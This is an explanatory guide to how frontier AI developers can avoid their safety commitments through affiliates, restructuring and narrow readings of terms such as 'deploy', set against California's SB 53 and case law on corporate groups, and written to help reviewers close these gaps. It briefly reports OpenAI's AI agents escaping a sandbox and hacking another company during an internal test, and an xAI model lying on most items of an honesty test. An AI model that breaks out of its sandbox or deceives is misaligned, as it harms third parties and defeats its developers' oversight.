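# How AI developers can avoid entrenched safety commitments through restructuring, affiliates and reinterpretation, and how to prevent it

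## What an entrenched AI safety commitment is, and how it can be avoided without being repealed

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents called *safety frameworks*, which specify what safeguards different AI capabilities require and when the company will not proceed. Some companies also give someone outside management a say in whether the company can change a promise. An *entrenched commitment* is a promise that its maker cannot change alone or through its ordinary decision-making process.

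Entrenchment makes a safety commitment hard to repeal, but it does much less to prevent *avoidance*, which means escaping the commitment's effect while its text stays in force. A company can do this by changing its corporate form, moving the work to another company, relocating, or interpreting the wording narrowly.

### What a safety framework contains

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all have a framework, and the major US developers promised world leaders at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would follow theirs, according to Gallagher's essay for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. At its core, a framework pairs capabilities with safeguards. One row of the table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical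 or biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards for these systems are filters that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, bounties for anyone who finds a way round the filters, and security measures against theft of the model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories of risk: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes three tiers of capability for each except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. At the top cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under the framework, if the remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI itself judges acceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards bring the risk down.

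These documents change often. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and a "living document", and issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and material updates go to a safety committee of the parent nonprofit's board "for oversight". Oversight is weaker than a veto, so the framework is not entrenched under the definition above.

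### The corporate vocabulary

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it. It holds its own property, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts. A promise by one company therefore does not bind a second company merely because the same people own both. Lawyers call this separate legal personality, and much of the avoidance of safety commitments depends on it.

A company that controls another is its *parent*, and the controlled company is a *subsidiary*. *Affiliate* is a broader term that covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies under the same control. A firm that looks like one company from outside is usually a group of these. People use "OpenAI", for example, to refer to several legal entities. OpenAI's framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's AI safety law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European Union's code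 of practice. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued in November 2026 after OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two other entities, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, plus a hundred placeholder defendants.

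A company's *charter* is its founding document, filed with the state. It overrides any internal policy, and directors usually need a shareholder vote to amend it. The *board* of directors oversees the company and appoints its chief executive. Shareholders elect the board, but their votes are not always proportional to their investment, because a charter can create *share classes* with different rights. For example, one class might carry ten votes a share, and another might appoint directors despite having almost no claim on profits.

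A *nonprofit corporation* has no shareholders and may not pay its surplus out to insiders. A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. They do not have to put the public benefit first. Anthropic's charter states its public benefit as to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Lévesque 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*).

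### How a company entrenches a promise

The most direct device is a consent right, under which a decision has no effect unless a named outsider agrees. Anthropic has a narrow consent right that requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve if it decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to existing risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A right to be consulted is weaker. Under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, the board had to consult the trust before making changes but did not need its approval.

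A supermajority rule leaves the decision with insiders but raises the share of votes needed, for example from half to two-thirds. It gives little protection if one friendly bloc already holds two-thirds of the votes.

A trust gives powers to people who must use them for a set purpose. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trust, designed for five trustees with no financial stake, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and so control the other three seats. Choosing directors gives the trust strong but indirect power over the company. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model go to the board.

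A company can also write the promise into its charter, or accept it as a regulator's condition. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, a memorandum with California's attorney general gave the nonprofit's safety committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI cannot rewrite that memorandum alone, which makes it more entrenched than anything in the company's published frameworks.

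### Repeal, open breach and avoidance

Repealing a commitment changes its text. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped what Gallagher describes as its core commitment, to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others raced on, the world could be less safe. Whether or not that argument is good, Anthropic made it in public, and anyone can compare the two versions of the policy.

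In an open breach, the company leaves the text in place and does what it forbids. Gallagher's example is xAI, whose August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time.

Avoidance is harder to see because the text stays in place and the company can say that it has complied. It is also hard to distinguish from breach. xAI argued in its defence that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding, which is a weak avoidance argument. Any developer accused of breach has a reason to argue something similar, so an outsider will often have to judge whether the developer's reading of the commitment is honest before they can tell whether the developer avoided the commitment or breached it.

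When a commitment can't be repealed, avoiding it can become more tempting. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, said in a passage Gallagher quotes that the earlier version put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to find its models not capable enough to cross a threshold. Crossing one would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure. But his account is insider testimony that a strict promise encourages people to interpret it conveniently, and entrenching the text does not reduce that pressure.

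### SB 53 and why the wording matters

Until recently, a developer that broke its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. That changed for large developers in January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. Large developers are broadly those that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and, together with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

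The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. Among them are:

- the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards it applies
- its use of outside assessors
- its protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- the risks of using its models internally

The Act also requires developers to publish a report with each new model and to notify the state of critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. It bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Breaches carry civil penalties. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

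The Act does not say what the safeguards must be. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "very light-touch", and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an arrangement in which developers design their own practices and government bodies check what developers claim about them. As a result, a sentence that a company drafted for its own website now helps determine the company's legal obligations.

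The first public dispute under the Act was over such a sentence. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability, but conceded that it had no definitive test for it and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. OpenAI says it is confident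 that it complied. Before 2026 this would not have been a legal dispute, but under SB 53 the reading of one clause may decide whether a company broke the law.

At least two developers now keep one document for legal compliance and another for their fuller ambitions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves SB 53's requirements to separate compliance frameworks. Gallagher finds Anthropic's compliance document much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and said that its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone testing a promise should therefore check which document contains it. That may not settle whether SB 53 covers the promise, because the law defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic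 risk, and a litigant could argue that a "voluntary" document qualifies too.

A developer can be accused of breaking the commitments in its own compliance document. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing several models without the risk tiers that its new framework promises. OpenAI again said it was in compliance.

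SB 53 does not itself entrench safety commitments. A developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. That may change, since in November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. Developers would then have less of their own wording to reinterpret, though people also test the limits of statutory definitions.

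### The five parts of a commitment

An invented company, Lab A, makes this promise: "Lab A will not deploy a frontier model that reaches threshold X until safeguard Y is in place; this sentence may be changed only with the consent of an independent trust." This promise is better than most real ones because it names a trigger and a safeguard and includes a proper consent right.

Any commitment of this sort has five parts that someone can attack, and each has its own exit.

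| Part | Lab A's wording | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | "Lab A" | An affiliate releases the model |
| What act triggers the duty | "deploy", "reaches threshold X" | Lab A calls the release a preview, or measures the model as just under X |
| Which assets it covers | "a frontier model" | Lab A transfers the weights, staff or computers to a company that has promised nothing |
| Which law governs it | No wording | Lab A moves to a place where the duty or the trust's rights are weaker |
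| Who interprets and enforces it | The trust, but only for changes to the sentence | Lab A decides for itself that Y is "in place", and no outsider has the right to sue |

Suppose a model reaches X and safeguard Y is a year away. Lab A's parent sets up a sister company, Lab B, which takes a licence to the weights and sells the model to the public without Y. The wording of the commitment has not changed, so nobody has to ask the trust for approval.

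Lab A might answer that it has deployed nothing. The promise doesn't define deployment, so it is unclear whether handing the weights to Lab B counts. The exit through the affiliate therefore also depends on an exit through the trigger, and exits often combine in this way. Closing one exit can also just lead developers to use another. If the promise covered "Lab A and its affiliates", it would apply to Lab B but not to an unrelated buyer.

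A commitment's trigger is the easiest part to avoid, since doing so requires no new company or filing. In its framework, Google promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. In response to a follow-up question, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations before launch. It may have done so, but its first answer depended on which model counted as new, which Google itself decided.

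### Ordinary motives

Companies usually restructure for reasons unrelated to escaping a safety promise. Building frontier models takes a huge amount of capital, and investors like corporate forms they recognise. Lévesque notes that Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round in September 2025 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. Companies also reorganise to lower their tax, or put a risky business in its own subsidiary so that a lawsuit there cannot reach the rest of the company. A European subsidiary such as OpenAI Ireland Limited is normal for any firm that sells in Europe.

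Lab B could have been set up for legitimate reasons. Perhaps its investors wanted a new company without old debts, and nobody mentioned safeguard Y. A test based only on bad intent would clear the deal, and the model would still go on sale without the safeguard. Intent is also hard to prove, since few boards record a wish to avoid their own commitments. A test based only on effects has a different drawback, because it treats a careless reorganisation the same as a deliberately evasive one.

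For someone reviewing a restructuring, it is more practical to start with its effects than with the company's intent. The reviewer can ask whether anyone in the group, or anyone who received its assets, could release a model at threshold X without safeguard Y and without the trust's consent. If no one could before the deal but someone can after it, the deal has made the commitment ineffective, whatever the reason for it. Intent matters more in deciding what to do about the gap. A company that opened it by accident should be willing to close it when someone points it out, so a refusal is some evidence that the gap was deliberate.

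## Finding which companies in a group are bound

Lab A's promise failed because Lab B, the sister company that sold the model, had never promised anything. A reviewer can often spot a gap like this in advance by comparing the companies that do the work with the *covered entities*, meaning the legal persons that a commitment or law actually binds. That takes four steps:

1. Identify the signatory by its full legal name.
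2. Draw a chart of the group, showing which company controls which.
3. Mark on the chart who trains the model, who holds the weights, who runs the model for customers and who sells it.
4. Read the scope clause, meaning the words that name whom the commitment covers, against each company on the chart.

A company that does any of the work in step 3 but falls outside the scope clause is a possible exit. Lab A's group looks like this:

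| Company | What it does | Does Lab A's promise bind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Owns Lab A and Lab B and appoints their directors | No |
| Lab A | Trains the model and holds the weights | Yes |
| Lab B | Holds a licensed copy of the weights, runs the model and sells it | No |

The promise binds one company out of three, and that company never deals with the public.

Step 3 is hard to do from outside. Terms of service usually name the seller, but a private company has little reason to publish which subsidiary owns its weights. Securities filings can help. SpaceX filed for a public share offering in May 2026, after merging with xAI. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) called the filing one of the most significant views into the legal issues around running a frontier AI platform.

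### The signatory

A brand name often doesn't show which company in a group has signed a commitment. In October 2025, the California Attorney General and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the top of the group, signed the memorandum that let OpenAI restructure (California Attorney General, 2025). A lawyer from OpenAI OpCo, LLC signed on the nonprofit's behalf. The new public benefit corporation, which runs the business, is not a party, although many of the promises are about what it will do, and a clause limits the terms to the parties.

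The memorandum applies to the corporation indirectly, through the nonprofit. The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The two companies also agreed to sign a separate contract that would, in effect, require the corporation to get approval for its safety decisions from the nonprofit's safety committee. If the corporation ignored the committee, the state would most naturally enforce the memorandum against the nonprofit, which would then have to enforce its contract with the corporation. The committee's authority extends to "controlled affiliates", so it probably doesn't cover a company that OpenAI partly owns but does not control.

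California's November 2026 lawsuit shows that even a state can be unsure which company in a group is bound. The suit names two OpenAI entities, but neither is the one that OpenAI's framework makes responsible for SB 53. The suit also includes placeholder defendants, which could let the state add that company later.

### Why a promise stays with the company that made it

*United States v. Bestfoods*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1998, is the leading American case on when a parent company is liable for its subsidiary's conduct. It arose under the federal Superfund law, which makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. A trial court had held two parent companies, CPC and Aerojet, liable as operators of a subsidiary's site. According to Waste360's *Are Parents Liable for Subsidiary Sin?*, the trial court gave weight to the fact that CPC had picked the subsidiary's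 board, made its own officials officers of the subsidiary, and let one of them shape the subsidiary's environmental policy. An appeals court reversed the decision.

The Supreme Court then unanimously set out two ways to hold a parent company liable, which the law firm Venable (1998) summarised. One is *veil piercing*, where a court disregards the separation between a company and its owner and makes the owner pay the company's debts. Courts do this only when someone has abused the corporate form, for example by using the company to commit fraud or by failing to run it as a separate company. The other is direct liability, which applies when the parent itself did what the statute regulates.

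Ordinary control of a subsidiary does not make a parent company directly liable. Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*, written by the firm that argued the case for Bestfoods, explains that under the Court's test the parent must have run the polluting site itself, not just the company that owns it. Sharing a director does not by itself make the parent liable, because the same person can "change hats" between the two companies. The parent does become directly liable if, for example, someone who works only for the parent manages the site's pollution in a way that goes beyond normal oversight.

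Suppose someone tries to hold Lab A's parent to Lab A's promise. The parent chose Lab B's directors, approved its budget and knew it would sell the model without safeguard Y. All of that is compatible with normal ownership. If Lab B has its own capital, accounts and board meetings, a veil-piercing claim against the parent would probably fail. Lab A is even less likely to be liable for what Lab B does, because it doesn't own Lab B.

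A promise from the parent is useful because the parent controls the other companies. If it promises that "no company we control will release this model without Y" and Lab B releases the model without Y, the parent has broken its own promise, so holding it responsible doesn't require piercing the corporate veil. A subsidiary can't credibly make the same promise, since it has no power over its parent or sister companies.

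*Bestfoods* concerned a pollution statute, and a court reading a contract or a public safety pledge would start from different law. But the Court relied on a general principle of company law and held that a statute must address that principle directly to displace it. Legislators can therefore bind a whole corporate group by writing that explicitly into the statute.

### SB 53's affiliate test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) considers corporate groups only when determining whether a developer is large. It defines a *frontier developer* as a person who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is *large* if "together with its affiliates" it had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. "Affiliate" has its usual meaning, which includes control through intermediaries.

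Say Lab A earned $400 million last year and Lab B earned $200 million. Lab A alone would be under the threshold, but the group's $600 million puts it over. Lab B's revenue has made Lab A a large frontier developer without giving Lab B any duties of its own, since Lab B has trained nothing. The effect on each company is as follows:

| Duty under SB 53 | Lab A without affiliates ($400 million) | Lab A with Lab B ($600 million) | Lab B, which trains no frontier model |
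|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes | No |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments | No | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes | No |
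| Give staff an anonymous channel for safety concerns | No | Yes | No |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes | No |

The last row comes from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which sets civil penalties only for large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, but they face no civil penalty under this section for breaching them. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

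The revenue test matters more because legislators raised its threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that an earlier version set the threshold at $100 million. Under that version, Lab A would have counted as large on its own revenue, so adding the rest of the group's revenue would have made no difference.

The test works well against a parent that tries to escape the Act by moving training to a smaller company in the group. If the parent moves the next training run to Lab B, which has $200 million in revenue, Lab A's $400 million still counts because the two are affiliates. Lab B becomes a large frontier developer and must publish its own framework. But that framework need not repeat Lab A's promise about threshold X, because the Act lets each developer choose its own thresholds.

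The test works much less well if the group splits up. If the parent sells Lab B to unrelated investors, Lab A has $400 million in revenue and Lab B has $200 million. Neither then has to publish or follow a framework, even if both train frontier models and their researchers, weights and combined revenue are unchanged. The sale might not end these duties immediately, because the Act uses revenue from the previous calendar year, and the definition doesn't specify whether a company that was an affiliate for only part of that year counts.

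The definition also has no test for control, such as a percentage of votes. Suppose Lab A sets up a venture with investment funds to deploy its models in large companies, and holds 40% of the shares and two of the five board seats. Lab A may have great practical influence because the venture depends on its models, but it could argue that it doesn't control the venture and that the venture's revenue shouldn't count. The definition also leaves open how to treat payments within a group. If $120 million of Lab A's $400 million were licence fees from Lab B, customers outside the group would have paid only $480 million. Lab A could argue that the group's collective revenue is below the threshold, though the word "gross" suggests that payments within the group count.

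The state has a chance to fix some of this. The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. They mostly can't do that now for private groups, which don't have to publish their revenue. "Affiliate" is not among the definitions to review, but the department could presumably recommend adding a control test to the definition of a large developer.

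### Companies that change or share a model

SB 53 has an advantage over a signed promise because it attaches its duties to whoever trained the model. A parent that orders a training run might count as having "initiated" it, much as a parent could be directly liable under *Bestfoods* for running a polluting site itself. But the definition also requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power, so a parent that ordered the run but left the computing to its subsidiary could argue that it isn't covered.

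That requirement also makes it unclear whether companies that modify someone else's model count as frontier developers. Suppose Lab A trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and Lab B fine-tunes it with another 10^24 to make it better at chemistry. The result is a frontier model, because the Act counts the original run and later modifications together. On the narrower reading, Lab B is not a frontier developer, because it used only a hundredth of the threshold amount itself, even though it made the change that matters for safety. On a broader reading, the operations in the original run also count towards Lab B's total, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to a calculation that includes them. I expect a company in Lab B's position would choose the narrower reading.

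Joint training raises a similar problem. In July 2026 SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the coding-software company Cursor were preparing to launch their first jointly developed model (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*). A reviewer would want to know which company supplied the computing power. If two unrelated companies each contributed 0.6 × 10^26 operations to one model, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would pass the threshold, but each company could argue that it had not used enough to be a frontier developer.

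A company can also take over the work without buying the company that made the promise. Suppose an unrelated firm, Lab C, hires most of Lab A's researchers and licenses its weights. Lab A's promise still binds it, but it has hardly anyone left to build a model that could reach threshold X. Lab C has made no promise, and although SB 53 would apply to it once it trained a frontier model of its own, it would then write its own thresholds.

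### Whom current frameworks name

Developers differ in how precisely they name the covered entity:

| Framework | Words that name the covered entity | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | "Google" | Whether it includes other companies owned by Google's parent, Alphabet |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "OpenAI OpCo LLC" and "OpenAI Ireland Limited" | What happens if another OpenAI company trains or sells a model |
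| xAI, June 2026 | "xAI LLC" | Whether anything binds SpaceX |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the work of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. It defines an external deployment as a release "to entities outside of Google" and an internal one as a release restricted to Google employees. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns businesses such as Waymo, which makes self-driving cars. Under a literal reading, giving Waymo a new model would be an external deployment, which generally requires a safety assessment first. Google could reply that it uses "Google" loosely to mean the whole group, so the release was internal.

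The bigger gap would open if another Alphabet company trained a frontier model, since the framework contains no promise on that company's behalf. One of the capability thresholds also depends on which company employs the researchers, because a model reaches it when it could take over all the AI-improvement work of "any team of researchers at Google" for about the same cost. If Alphabet moved its best AI researchers to a sister company, Google would measure its models against the teams that remained. There is no sign that Alphabet plans this, but defining "Google" to include its affiliates would remove the problem.

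OpenAI's framework is more exact. It identifies the Irish company as the "provider" of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union and gives that company's board oversight of their risks for EU purposes, so a regulator knows which company to approach. But the framework can't determine which company is bound under SB 53. If another OpenAI company had trained a model, the Act would apply to that company regardless of the framework.

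A safety framework can name the right company without specifying who inside it makes decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are sometimes unclear about who has the authority to decide. Under Google's framework, for instance, updates go to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it doesn't name.

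### xAI after the SpaceX merger

xAI is a useful test because it published a framework before it became part of a larger group and another one afterwards. The framework that xAI (2025) issued in December 2025 declared that it complied with SB 53. It also set two numerical conditions for deploying a model: the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on the MASK honesty test.

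In February 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI would merge with SpaceX, his rocket company, in a deal that valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). xAI's next framework (2026) took effect on June 30. It doesn't mention SpaceX or SB 53, and it drops both numerical conditions. xAI now promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The framework refers to "risk tiers" for making that judgment but doesn't set any out.

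The merger may not have caused these changes. The new framework borrows much of its vocabulary from the EU's code of practice, so xAI may have rewritten it for European regulators. It is also fuller than the old one in some respects, naming harmful manipulation as one of four main areas of risk and promising a full risk assessment at least once a year. By dropping the numbers, xAI repealed a commitment rather than avoiding it. A reviewer should look for the published justification that SB 53 requires for such a change and ask which document xAI now relies on to comply with the Act.

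The merger matters more for who is bound. The framework's promises cover only xAI LLC, so its parent, SpaceX, could train or sell a model without breaking any of them. SB 53 would partly close this gap. SpaceX would become a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model, and its revenue already counts towards xAI's total because the two are affiliates. The Act would then require SpaceX to have a framework, but SpaceX could write a weaker one than xAI's.

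Name changes have made the group harder to follow. xAI officially became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), a week after the framework took effect under the old name. By October, Musk was planning to rename it SpaceXSI, after President Trump called on people to use the term "super intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). A renamed company keeps its obligations, but someone who searches for the safety framework of the company now selling the model may not find it. This is a good reason to record legal names and registration numbers in step 1.

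### Does limiting a parent's liability change behaviour?

All this matters more because companies behave differently depending on whether a parent has to answer for its subsidiary. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) provides the best evidence of this, by studying pollution after the *Bestfoods* decision.

Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's site. In some regions, a parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. In others, a court had to pierce the veil to make the parent pay. *Bestfoods* abolished the broader tests, so parents gained protection in the regions that had used them, while little changed elsewhere. Akey and Appel could therefore compare how pollution changed in the two groups of regions. About half of the plants were in regions where parents gained protection.

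The data came from the Environmental Protection Agency's register of toxic emissions for 1994 to 2003 and covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Comparing plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, helps rule out that some companies or industries were getting dirtier anyway. Over the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic emissions into the ground by about 5–9% relative to other plants.

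Akey and Appel found that the plants polluted more because they cut back by 15–17% on changes to their production processes that would have reduced pollution. Output and employment didn't measurably change, so higher production doesn't explain the increase. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as expected, since a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay.

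A second study offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, each additional layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions. Extra layers could encourage pollution, or companies could be putting their dirtiest plants in the lowest layers. The second would still be a form of avoidance, but the structure wouldn't have created any extra pollution.

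This probably applies only weakly to SB 53's penalties. A large developer's group has revenue of more than $500 million a year, and a fine of $1 million is unlikely to bankrupt a subsidiary, so a parent gains little from being shielded from it. The shield matters more when the liability is for a disaster. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Lab B, with revenue of $200 million, could not pay for damage on that scale. Its parent would lose what it had invested in Lab B and the victims would bear most of the rest, whereas the group would have to pay the full price of Safeguard Y now.

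The chemical companies faced a similar choice and spent less on prevention. The effect could be larger or smaller for AI developers. The plants were still subject to other pollution rules after *Bestfoods*, which may have limited the increase in pollution, and AI developers have fewer such rules. But an AI group that sells everything under one brand may fear for its reputation whichever subsidiary is at fault. The finding about insolvency is probably the most useful one for a reviewer. A Lab B with little capital and no insurance deserves more suspicion than one that could pay for the harm its model might do.

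## Checking what counts as deployment, release and a frontier model

A commitment can bind the right company and still not apply to what it does. Most safety promises depend on a few *trigger terms*, words such as "deployment" or "frontier model" whose meaning decides whether a duty applies. Lab A's promise has four, none of which Lab A defined: "deploy", "frontier model", "reaches" and "in place".

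A reviewer should list every term that triggers a commitment, find its definition, and note which terms have none. The reviewer should then test each definition against borderline cases, such as internal use by staff, a public preview, access for a few partners, a fine-tuned version, or publication of the weights. Finally, the reviewer should find out who decides doubtful cases. This often matters most, because no definition covers every case, and whoever decides the rest controls how far the commitment reaches.

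### What "deploy" covers

SB 53 defines both of the main terms that trigger its requirements, as AGORA's copy of the Act shows. OpenAI's older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines neither term but gives examples. The newer Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, takes its definition of a model from the statutes.

| Document | Releasing a model | Which models |
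|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No definition of "deployment"; the examples include some internal systems | No definition of "frontier model"; two OpenAI models serve as examples |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No definition of "deployed externally" | Frontier models under SB 53, and general-purpose models with "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act |

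Google's framework is clearer than either of OpenAI's on the first point, since it separates releases outside Google from releases restricted to Google's employees.

The differences show up when a reviewer tries the definitions on particular acts. Suppose Lab A has a model above the compute threshold and has adopted the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as its own:

| What Lab A does | Is it deployment under SB 53? | Does the Preparedness Framework's wording cover it? |
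|---|---|---|
| Lets its own staff use the model | No | Yes, if it is an agent that substantially advances the frontier |
| Opens a "preview" to the public | Yes, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation | Yes |
| Sells access to three partners | Yes | Probably |
| Lets outside researchers test it | No | Unclear |
| Releases a fine-tuned version | Yes, but a new report is due only if Lab A has "substantially modified" the model | Only if the version might reach a new capability threshold |
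| Publishes the weights | Yes | Yes, if its existing safety reports no longer fit |
| Licenses it to Lab B, its sister company | Unclear | Unclear |

Under SB 53, whether a release counts as deployment depends on its purpose, even if the developer calls it a "preview". Every preview produces feedback, so a developer could argue that it opened a model to a million people mainly to evaluate it. That argument would be hard to believe if the developer charged them for access.

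The Lab B row shows a bigger problem, which is that SB 53 doesn't define "third party". Lab B is a separate legal person, so on a literal reading Lab A deploys the model when it hands the model to Lab B. But Lab A could argue that a sister company isn't a third party. If a court agreed, Lab A wouldn't have deployed the model. Lab B sells it to the public but isn't a frontier developer, because it hasn't trained any models. Neither company would then have to publish a report on the model. A court might well find that Lab A made the model available to the public through Lab B, but adding "including an affiliate" to the definition of deployment would settle the question.

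Internal use is never deployment under SB 53, but a large developer's framework must still describe how it manages the risks of internal use, and how it reviews those risks before using a model "extensively internally". The Act doesn't define "extensively". Internal use matters because a model can be dangerous before any release. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI's models hacked another company in 2026 during an internal test.

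The Act does not define "substantially modified" either. It requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so each developer sets its own test for which modifications count.

Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think shows how much room that leaves. Google maintained that the updated mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, but a week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests. Gallagher infers from the timing alone that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. Nobody outside Google could tell which model they were using, so they couldn't tell whether the trigger had been met.

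### Counting the compute

A threshold of 10^26 operations is open to interpretation, though less obviously than a word like "substantial", because it depends on which operations count. Suppose Lab A trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 0.2 × 10^26. The model is 10% below the threshold if only the original run counts, but 10% above it, at 1.1 × 10^26, if the fine-tuning counts too.

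SB 53 counts the computing power used for both the first run and the fine-tuning, as well as for reinforcement learning and any other material modification the developer makes. The fine-tuned model is therefore a frontier model, even though the original model was not. Lab A may have become a frontier developer before the fine-tuning, because the Act covers a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power. If Lab A planned the fine-tuning from the start, its duties probably began with the first run.

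None of this applies to Lab A's own promise. If Lab A had written only "a model trained with more than 10^26 operations", it could say that "trained" meant only the original run. The simplest fix is to copy the statute's counting rule into the promise.

Even the statute's rule has gaps. Lab A could make two specialised versions of the 0.9 × 10^26 model, one for chemistry and one for coding, using 0.06 × 10^26 operations on each. All the training together would use 1.02 × 10^26 operations, but each version would use only 0.96 × 10^26, including the original model's training, so neither seems to be a frontier model.

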